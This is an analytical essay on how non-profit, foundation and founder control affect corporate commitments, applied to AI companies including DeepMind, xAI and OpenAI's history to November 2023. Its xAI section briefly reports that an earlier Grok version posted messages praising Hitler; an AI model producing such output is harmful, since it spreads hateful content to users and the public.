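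A seller's reputation can also protect buyers. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extended the model to repeated sales and found that entrepreneurs prefer the for-profit form when they can sustain a reputation. That seems right for restaurants but much less so for nursing homes, because few families choose a nursing home more than once.

Glaeser and Shleifer list long-term care among the sectors that non-profits dominate, yet about 70% of US nursing homes are for-profit (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, 2021). This seems to conflict with their theory, because nursing home customers are the least able to judge quality and so have the most reason to prefer non-profits. The likely explanation is that for-profit homes lose little revenue when buyers expect worse care from them. Government pays about 75%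 of the average home's revenue, and patients tend to go to the nearest home whatever its quality. In the model, for-profits dominate when buyers won't pay more for a trustworthy provider, even where trustworthiness would do the most good.

### Deaths in hospitals, dialysis centres and nursing homes

The most cited comparison is a review by Devereaux and colleagues (2002), who pooled 14 studies of US hospitals. According to *Does Ownership Matter* (2014), an overview of reviews on the subject, they found that patients in for-profit hospitals were 2.0% more likely to die than patients in non-profit ones (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 50 of every 1,000 patients died at a non-profit hospital, 51 would die at a for-profit one. A separate study of deaths around birth, covering 1.6 million patients in 243 hospitals, found a larger gap of 9.5%. Devereaux's group also pooled eight studies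 of dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profits. For-profit hospitals were also paid 19% more for their care, although results varied widely across the studies behind that figure.

Newer studies of the same kind report bigger differences. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 non-profit hospitals in ten US states, using 1.17 million admissions of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. After adjusting for hospital characteristics and how ill the patients were, they estimated that for-profits had about 5 more deaths within 30 days per 1,000 surgical patients and 11 more per 1,000 medical patients. At this sample's death rates, the 2% difference Devereaux reported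 would mean fewer than 2 additional deaths per 1,000.

Differences in nurse staffing accounted statistically for 40% to 45% of the gap. In for-profit hospitals 71% of nurses reported that their staffing was unsafe, against 54% in non-profits. Yet the for-profits had an average operating margin of 6.9%, while the non-profits were losing 1.8%. The for-profits had more money to hire nurses but thinner staffing, which is what the model would predict and fits poorly with the idea that firms behave better when they can afford to. Some of their margin, though, presumably came from hiring fewer nurses. The staffing measure is also weak, since it rests on the opinions of about nine nurses per for-profit hospital and twenty per non-profit.

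Australian evidence on long-term care is similar. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (2026) found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in cities and a 17% higher risk in the surrounding regions, after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses. But they were no more likely to need an emergency department or an unplanned hospital stay. If worse care caused the additional deaths, one would expect at least some increase in these too.

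Heart attack deaths show the opposite pattern. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports that 6.26% of US patients at for-profit hospitals died in hospital, against 6.53% at non-profits, although the for-profits' patients were readmitted more often within 30 days. Deaths in hospital are a weaker measure than the one McHugh and colleagues used, which also counts deaths after discharge, because a hospital that sends patients elsewhere sooner will record fewer deaths even if no more patients survive.

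All of these studies compare different institutions at one time, so they have to assume that the patients and places are otherwise alike. Dialysis studies show how easily this assumption can fail. In the initial comparison in *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, patients at non-profit centres had 5% fewer hospital admissions than those at for-profits. The gap shrank to 2% once the researchers allowed for region and for how long the centre had been under the same owner. It disappeared when they also allowed for whether a patient had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis, which no dialysis centre could have influenced. Many patients had no record of this, so the last comparison covers fewer people. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities*, which followed US patients from 1998 to 2003, found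 similar death rates at both types of centre, whereas Devereaux's pooled estimate was a 9% difference.

Following the same institution before and after its owner changes is better than comparing different institutions, because its location and most of its staff stay the same. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 US hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. Death rates, measured quality of care and the share of poor patients changed by about the same amount in both groups. *Changes in hospital efficiency after privatization* found that German hospitals that became for-profit gained efficiency, with no sign that quality fell as a result. It attributes this partly to the requirement that German hospitals publish quality reports,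 which would make contract failure less of a problem.

These results are evidence against a large, immediate effect of legal form in hospitals. They aren't conclusive, because a hospital close to conversion may already behave like a for-profit, and a culture of care may take more than a few years to fade. But McHugh's effect is large enough that, if ownership itself caused most of it, I would expect to see some trace of it in Joynt's data.

 

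Stronger profit incentives have done the clearest harm in nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues followed about 12,400 for-profit US homes from 2000 to 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. These firms buy companies, usually with borrowed money, to resell them at a profit within a few years. The researchers found that after a purchase, the share of short-stay patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average. The homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, so this figure understates the effect.

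To get round this, the researchers used the distance from each patient's home to the nearest facilities, which strongly affects which nursing home people enter but shouldn't otherwise affect whether they die. They found that going to a nursing home owned by a private equity firm raised the risk of death by 11%, or very roughly 17 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Gupta and colleagues reported the same 11% in the 2024 peer-reviewed version. Hours worked by nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, fell by 3%.

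The study tests the idea behind non-profit control, that people who gain more from each dollar saved will cut more. It does not test non-profit control itself, because every home in the sample was for-profit both before and after the purchase. It also shows that money can leave a home without being reported as profit. The homes' reported net income did not change after a purchase, but their interest payments more than tripled and their rents and fees to the new owners rose. A regulator who checked only whether a non-profit paid dividends would miss payments of this kind.

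The harm from private equity appears in some care settings but not others. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026), which also compared changes over time, found no meaningful change in hospital stays after private equity firms bought family doctors' practices, and a slight fall in emergency visits. For hospitals, *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4% rise in falls, infections and similar events after a purchase, relative to other hospitals. The evidence on nursing homes is also limited, given the attention it gets. *Care or Profit* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) searched for studies of private equity in US nursing homes, and only 12 of 343 articles met its standards.

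Most of these findings fit the reading that profit incentives do the most damage where nobody can respond to bad quality. Patients can change family doctors after a bad visit, and insurers and regulators watch hospitals fairly closely, but nursing home residents can rarely complain or leave. Legal form probably matters in such settings too, though the direct evidence is still mostly cross-sectional, which is weaker.

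Duggan (2000) casts doubt on whether non-profits respond to money differently from for-profits. In 1990 California began paying more to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Private non-profit hospitals reacted much as for-profits did, by attracting the most profitable of these patients away from public hospitals. Glaeser and Shleifer note that the non-profits then saved their windfalls instead of spending them. The money enriched no owner and remained tied to a charitable purpose, but it did little for the poor patients the state had meant it to help. The non-distribution constraint restricts where a surplus may go but has much less effect on how eagerly an organisation pursues one.

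### Foundations that own companies

Foundation-owned companies are much closer than non-profit hospitals to the structures that AI companies have tried. A non-profit hospital treats patients itself, whereas in a foundation-owned company a non-profit foundation holds the controlling votes in an ordinary business, which can have other shareholders and pay its managers in shares. Denmark has the best-known examples, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A Danish founder who gives shares to such a foundation cannot take them back, and a public authority supervises what the foundation does with them.

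Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has spent much of his career studying how foundation-owned companies perform. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that listed Danish companies under foundation control did at least as well as others, though economists might expect them to do badly because nobody at the top gets rich by making them efficient. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies kept the same owners and managers for longer and borrowed less. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite Danish research in which about 60% of these companies survived for forty years, against about 10% of other companies.

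That last comparison probably overstates the benefit of foundation ownership. Founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded, and most business failures come early, so the foundation-owned group excludes many of the likely failures from the start. The results on performance are harder to dismiss, and they are good evidence that non-profit control need not ruin a business.

Foundation-owned companies are much weaker evidence about ethics. Carlsberg's foundation funds scientific research from beer profits, and another Danish foundation, Augustinus, has long been a major owner of tobacco companies. A foundation can do good with its dividends while the company that pays them behaves like any other in its industry. The nursing home model helps explain why, because in that model the law limits the gain of the manager who decides how much care to give. In a foundation-owned company,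 the law limits what the foundation's directors can take, but the managers who run the business may still have shares and bonuses worth millions.

### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company, owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and has about 77% of the votes. Out of every 100 shares, it holds 24 that carry ten votes each and 4 that carry one, which gives it 244 of the 316 votes. The foundation's charter commits it to providing a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to supporting scientific and humanitarian causes.

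In 2025 the foundation used those votes to elect a new board at Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy. The company had lost more than half its market value in about a year as its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it, and its chief executive had left. In October the foundation and the board disagreed about how many directors to replace, and the chair and six other directors announced that they would go. In November the foundation elected the new board under Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

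Public Citizen worried, in OpenAI's case, that a non-profit can end up under the control of the company it is supposed to direct. Novo Nordisk shows that this isn't inevitable. Its foundation had a secure majority of votes, its own income and a chair who knew the business, and it replaced most of the company's board within weeks.

However, the foundation acted to win back sales, and any impatient investor with 77% of the votes might have done the same. The decision did not test whether the foundation would keep a promise that lost the company money. Insulin prices in the United States were a better test, and a Senate inquiry reported in 2021 that Novo Nordisk had raised its list prices in step with its investor-owned competitors.

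Sørensen's double role also has a drawback. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that companies tended to perform better when the foundation kept more distance from their management, for instance through separate boards. But a guardian needs to know the company well enough to challenge it, and the people who do have usually worked there.

### The Hershey Trust

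Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, left his shares to a trust that runs a school for children in need. By 2002 the trust controlled about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods and had more than half its wealth in the company. Its trustees decided to sell to spread the risk, a reasonable aim for a charity that depends on its investments. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley eventually offered about $12.5 billion for the whole company.

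The people of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for the factory and protested. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it on 4 September, about six weeks after the plan became public. Two weeks later the trustees voted to reject Wrigley's offer. The legislature then added legal requirements for trustees who want to sell such a company, including notice to the attorney general.

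The blocked Hershey sale is strong evidence that a state attorney general can quickly stop a non-profit from giving up control of a company. It is less clear that Fisher, the attorney general, defended the trust's purpose, which was to serve the schoolchildren, because the sale would have made their school richer and more financially secure. He was running for governor at the time and may have wanted the town's votes. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated from share prices that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust itself.

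The outcome may still reassure someone who mainly wants to keep a powerful company under non-profit control, but it depended on an official who had his own reasons to act. An attorney general who wanted an industry's jobs or donations could have equally good political reasons not to intervene.

### From chocolate and care homes to AI

A company could sell 90% of itself to investors and remain under non-profit control. If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the foundation keeps a majority of votes as long as it holds more than one-eleventh of the capital, or about 9%. The OpenAI Foundation similarly appoints the board of OpenAI Group PBC while owning only part of its stock. But Danish foundation-owned companies have mostly grown from their own earnings, with little debt, so they have seldom needed money from investors in a hurry. Companies are most likely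 to bargain away a commitment when they do, even if the foundation that controls them can't be outvoted. Glaeser and Shleifer's result about profits also applies especially strongly to AI, because the more a company could be worth, the more its founders and staff give up by staying under non-profit control.

A bigger problem is that foundations move slowly. Patience is their great strength, but even the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which acted forcefully, replaced the company's board more than a year after the share price started to fall. AI companies now release new frontier models every few months. The Hershey case moved faster because the sale was a single public event that a judge could forbid. An AI company can decide internally to shorten a safety test, and an attorney general might hear of it only after the model's release, if at all.

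The people at risk also differ. Nursing home residents are customers, or someone pays for them, and in the model their families reward an entrepreneur who accepts the non-profit constraint. Suppose instead that the missing hours of care hurt only strangers. Families would then pay the full $200 to either kind of home, and the entrepreneur would get $120 from the for-profit but only $40 from the non-profit, so no selfish founder would choose the constraint. If it were imposed on her, or she chose it out of conscience, she would still provide four hours instead of two, because the constraint reduces what she gains from cutting care, whoever is hurt. She does have to care somewhat about the strangers, since with no conscience or reputation to lose she would cut everything in either form. The theory therefore still gives a reason to want non-profit control of a technology that endangers outsiders,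 but it predicts that the market will rarely supply it and that founders who adopt it will be constantly tempted to abandon it.

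## Google DeepMind and xAI: commitments with no outside guardian

The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace most of Novo Nordisk's board because it held 77% of the votes. No outside body has that power over Google DeepMind or xAI. Google owns DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, so DeepMind's commitments depend on Google's policy. DeepMind's founders tried for years to get an outside guardian and failed. xAI's commitments depend on the word of Elon Musk, who started the company in 2023 with a mild legal commitment and later dropped it.

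### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted Google to keep their AI out of military use and to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee it. According to a book review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board.

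Mallaby's book draws on people from both sides of DeepMind's internal quarrels. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing* reports that he talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours and to over a hundred people in and around DeepMind, including Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis. Hassabis probably still had the most time to give his version.

The ethics board effectively lapsed after one informal meeting in 2015, according to a timeline by the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch that *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* reproduces. The terms of the sale are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke them. The founders had the best reason to object, but they had sold their shares and could only threaten to leave.

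DeepMind's founders spent years pressing Google to make the company semi-independent, with its own board and a legal structure like a non-profit's. They argued that no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended without the independence they wanted.

Google had ordinary reasons to refuse the founders' plan, under which it would have kept paying for research it no longer directed. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off a £1.1 billion debt the laboratory owed it. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. Founders who want an outside guardian should probably write its powers into the charter before they take the money.

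Hassabis decided it was better to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a say in decisions. He has said that "safety isn't about governance structures", and he doubts that a board set up to oversee AI would act well in a crisis. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from the laboratory, replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, but also owns shares in the company, has friends among his colleagues and works with less transparency. Turner is right that having a say in decisions doesn't remove that pressure. Hassabis's doubts about boards are also reasonable, but they are a better argument for choosing directors carefully than for having no outside directors.

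Competition then made caution harder. Five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Around the same time, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for releasing models gradually had broken down by then, as one would expect from the argument from competition.

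### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Staff protests led to Google's best-known promise about military AI. In 2018 the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and dozens resigned, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and days later AP reported its new pledge to keep its AI out of weapons, any other technology meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

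That wording was specific enough for outsiders to recognise at least a flagrant breach. But no outsider could enforce it, because it was a company policy that Google could rewrite at any time, and the closest thing it had to a guardian was Google's own staff.

Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job. The expected profit it gave up was much less than $10 billion. If Google had a one-in-ten chance of winning and a 20% profit margin, for example, it gave up $200 million.

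On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The 2018 principles had already allowed other risky projects when Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Turner's account suggests that Google now applies much the same test to weapons, which means it judges for itself, case by case, projects that it used to ban outright. Hassabis has told staff that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with removing the bans.

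Google still turned down some military work after the change. On 11 February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* notes that Google's official reason was a lack of resources. If the ethics review was the real reason, the withdrawal is the best evidence in Google's favour, because the company gave up a chance at the prize for a principle it no longer had in writing.

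Two months later Google signed a much broader deal. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) dates the signing to 27 April. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

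Lawyers doubt that the "should not" clause binds anyone. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

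Staff protested again, but this time they lost. About 600 signed a letter before the deal and roughly 1,000 had signed by early May, when the company was about twice as large as in 2018. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's British employees had begun campaigning for a union. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, thinks layoffs have weakened employees' bargaining power. She also says that after 2018 Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. In 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

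Turner tried to persuade the people at the top instead. He reasoned that Google would hardly notice if a hundred engineers left but could not easily replace ten of its best. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms, a review body and a yearly report to the company's AI staff, so that managers could not override the reviewers in secret. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never gave him an assessment before Google signed the deal. He was a disappointed participant, but his account includes facts that weaken his case, such as Google's withdrawal from the drone contest. He also added a note when Jeff Dean, the chief scientist he had criticised for staying, left in August, though nothing public ties Dean's departure to the deal.

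The deal's money explains little by itself. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns that much in revenue in less than five hours. The threat behind the deal probably mattered more. According to Turner, a Pentagon memo of January 2026 gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google had a large government business to protect. A non-profit laboratory with the same customer would have felt this government pressure too.

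But that threat can't explain why Google removed the pledge, because Google did so eleven months before the memo. Its leaders may have sincerely changed their minds, as many people did about military technology after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together toward that goal. Changing one's mind can be ethical, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company will drop once it finds a good reason.

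One 2018 promise that formally remains is the public pledge DeepMind and Hassabis signed to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believes signatories who stay at Google are now breaking it. They could reply that selling a general-purpose model is different from supporting a weapon. Either way, Google can no longer easily tell whether it is keeping the pledge, because it may never learn how the military uses its AI on classified networks.

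### xAI's benefit-corporation status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, with the stated aim to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report on xAI's impact. On paper, these requirements were stricter than Delaware's, which let a PBC report only to its shareholders, and only every two years.

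By 9 May 2024, xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. The change went largely unnoticed until August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings that a watchdog group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had uncovered. xAI had never published an impact report, according to Dailymotion's summary of CNBC's reporting.

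Meanwhile, others kept describing xAI as a benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) did so in May 2025, as did Musk's own lawyer that month in a court document for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The crypto exchange MEXC quotes the document on its news page. The lawyer may not have known about the change. But if a company can drop a legal commitment without its founder's lawyer noticing, the commitment can't have affected its daily decisions much.

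Hardly anyone could tell whether xAI's impact was positive "taken as a whole", but the lack of a published report was obvious. Enforcement was up to the shareholders, and Musk was the most powerful of them. Keeping the promise would have cost little more than an assessment. No public evidence shows that investors asked xAI to drop the status, though pressure from them is one possible explanation, since xAI announced about two weeks later that it had raised $6 billion. Anthropic, however, raised billions as a PBC.

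In May 2024 xAI joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework, with rules for handling severe risks from its models. It released a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, another watchdog group, pointed out that xAI missed the 10 May deadline. In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish. The day before the release, an earlier version of Grok had posted messages praising Hitler. xAI published the finished framework in August, about three months late.

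xAI more likely missed the date because nobody with any power over the company cared about it than because of competition. It had already written a draft, and finishing it would not have delayed Grok 4 by much. xAI did eventually publish the framework, and public criticism may have helped.

AllMind AI's *Elon Musk's xAI secretly dropped its benefit corporation status while fighting OpenAI* also mentions a legal challenge by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over pollution from the gas turbines at xAI's data centre. Benefit corporation status would probably not have helped the neighbours, because they were not shareholders.

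SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Before the merger, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX but had about 79% of its votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names Musk among the founders whose companies served as a model for keeping control after a listing. The public can now own part of xAI through SpaceX but can't outvote Musk. The listing makes SpaceX more transparent, since a listed company has to disclose changes to its charter and can't easily hide one for over a year.

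### The case for founder control

Founders usually keep control through shares with extra votes, known as dual-class stock. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

The best argument for the arrangement is that a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse investors' demands. The alarm maker's founders own 20% of its shares and have 71% of its votes. Suppose that independent testing costs the company $5 million a year and that the founders would give up at most $2 million of their own money for it. If they owned the whole company, they would skip the testing. Because they own only a fifth of the shares, they pay $1 million, so they test, and the investors pay the other $4 million even if they object.

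Craigslist's two controlling shareholders passed up revenue for years because they liked the site as it was. Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of its shares, has let its virtual-reality division lose more than $70 billion despite complaints from investors. That spending was a business bet, so it is evidence of his power rather than his ethics. A founder with similar control who cared as much about safety could evidently spend heavily on it.

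Founder control doesn't necessarily hurt investors either. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single share class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because only the most promising companies can get investors to accept dual-class shares.

Zuckerberg may have used his position to promote safety in 2026. In September, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported. He was also suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. Companies also delay models because of poor performance or a shortage of computing power.

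Dated records could settle much of this if they showed that Muse was otherwise ready, which test result held it back, what Meta expected the delay to cost, and what its engineers fixed before release. Even then, founder control would deserve the credit only if investors or senior managers had pressed for an earlier release and Zuckerberg had overruled them. If Meta's shareholders were content to wait, a company with one vote per share could have delayed the release too.

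### A founder who changes his mind

A founder who can overrule investors can protect a commitment from them, but can also overrule anyone who wants the company to keep it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of its votes, so they could have protected the weapons pledge against every other shareholder. Google dropped it anyway. Founder control does not protect a commitment when the founders, or the managers they trust, stop believing in it.

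The alarm maker's founders bear only $1 million of the $5 million spent on ethics, but they would bear the same share if they spent the money on anything else they wanted, such as a racing team. Directors who object can resign, but the founders' votes decide who fills the seats that shareholders elect. Minority shareholders can sue if a founder enriches himself at the company's expense, but they would have a much weaker case if he abandoned an ethical policy that reduced their profits.

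Founder control also ends when the founder dies or sells, and the Craigslist ruling limits what founders can arrange for afterwards.

Founders could give an outside body a veto over weakening one particular promise and keep their votes on everything else. The alarm maker, for example, could require its trust to approve any change to the testing rule. The founders would lose little if they never meant to change the rule. They might fear that the trustees would judge badly in a crisis, as Hassabis fears of governance boards. But if they keep the power to change the rule themselves, customers have to trust that they will never want to use it.

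## OpenAI to 2023: the non-profit board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI had from the start the outside oversight that DeepMind's founders wanted but never got. Its non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor had the votes to prevent it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

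### Why OpenAI started as a non-profit

In May 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, became public through Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI therefore began with the argument that somebody will build AI anyway, and companies now use the same argument to justify continuing to compete.

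That December, Altman, Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that researchers without financial obligations could focus better on doing good. According to Not For Private Gain, the founders also believed that a developer with a profit motive would harm the public. Donors committed $1 billion but gave much less. According to OpenAI, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024).

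In November 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk replied that an ordinary corporation with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This promise is much more specific than a mission to benefit humanity, but OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals shared its values and how close they were. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out, according to Index.vn's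 *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### The quarrel over control

In 2017 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. The founders concluded from this work that progress depended on computing power, and that they needed far more of it than donors would pay for. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost up to $10 billion. That summer he, Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they then fell out over who would control it.

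OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' messages in response to Musk's lawsuit, but it chose which ones to publish, so the selection favours its side. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the job of chief executive. In September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow eventually to sixteen, which would have left his four appointees with a quarter of the votes. But each new director would have needed the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept blocking candidates who would dilute his control.

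On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. In the same email they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and so had not pressed Musk about control. This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of shares can change how people judge a safeguard, because the people affected said so at the time.

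Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told the others they could leave or continue OpenAI as a non-profit. He would stop funding it until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic action. According to OpenAI, he wanted his car company, Tesla, to absorb it. He left the board in February.

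Musk told the story differently in his lawsuit, which a court dismissed in 2026 because he had filed it too late. He said he gave $38 million to a charity, which Altman and Brockman then "stole" by building a for-profit company that became "the main thing" at OpenAI (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He said new investors would have diluted the majority stake he had asked for. Altman testified that Musk had once suggested taking 90% (Luciano-Adams, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, 2026). Altman also testified that when the other founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

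The messages are awkward for both sides. Musk can't have objected to a for-profit OpenAI on principle, since he had his wealth manager register one as a public benefit corporation in September 2017. Altman said he was enthusiastic about the non-profit eighteen months before OpenAI announced its own for-profit company. Still, Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Musk applies to founder control in general. They thought a founder's present intentions were a poor guide to what he would do once the company came close to AGI.

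### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that took over most of the staff and could offer investors and employees a return. The non-profit's board controlled the partnership, with safeguards set out in OpenAI (2019). Investors and employees signed agreements that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for instance on payouts.

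To see how the 100-fold cap on returns worked, suppose one of the first investors paid $10 million for 1% of all future payouts.

| Total payouts | 1% share | Investor keeps | Non-profit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Until total payouts reach $100 billion, this investor gains as much from each dollar of profit as she would in an ordinary company, so she has the same reason to press for faster releases. The non-distribution constraint weakens that motive from the first dollar. The cap mainly gave the non-profit a claim on the proceeds if the company became enormously successful.

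In its tax filing for 2019, the year it set up the partnership, OpenAI still described its goal as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return (Fortune, 2026).

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 but got no board seat and no formal power to appoint or remove directors. However, it supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, and both became important when the board dismissed Altman.

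The directors also depended on Altman for information. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure was designed to resist investors but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. The leaders often failed to do so. Helen Toner, another director, learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Seven years earlier, Altman had wanted the board to approve dangerous releases in advance. ChatGPT may not have been dangerous in that sense, but directors cannot judge whether a product is dangerous before its release if they only learn of it afterward.

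### November 2023

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in 2025 that he had been waiting until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine to six and the votes needed for a majority from five to four.

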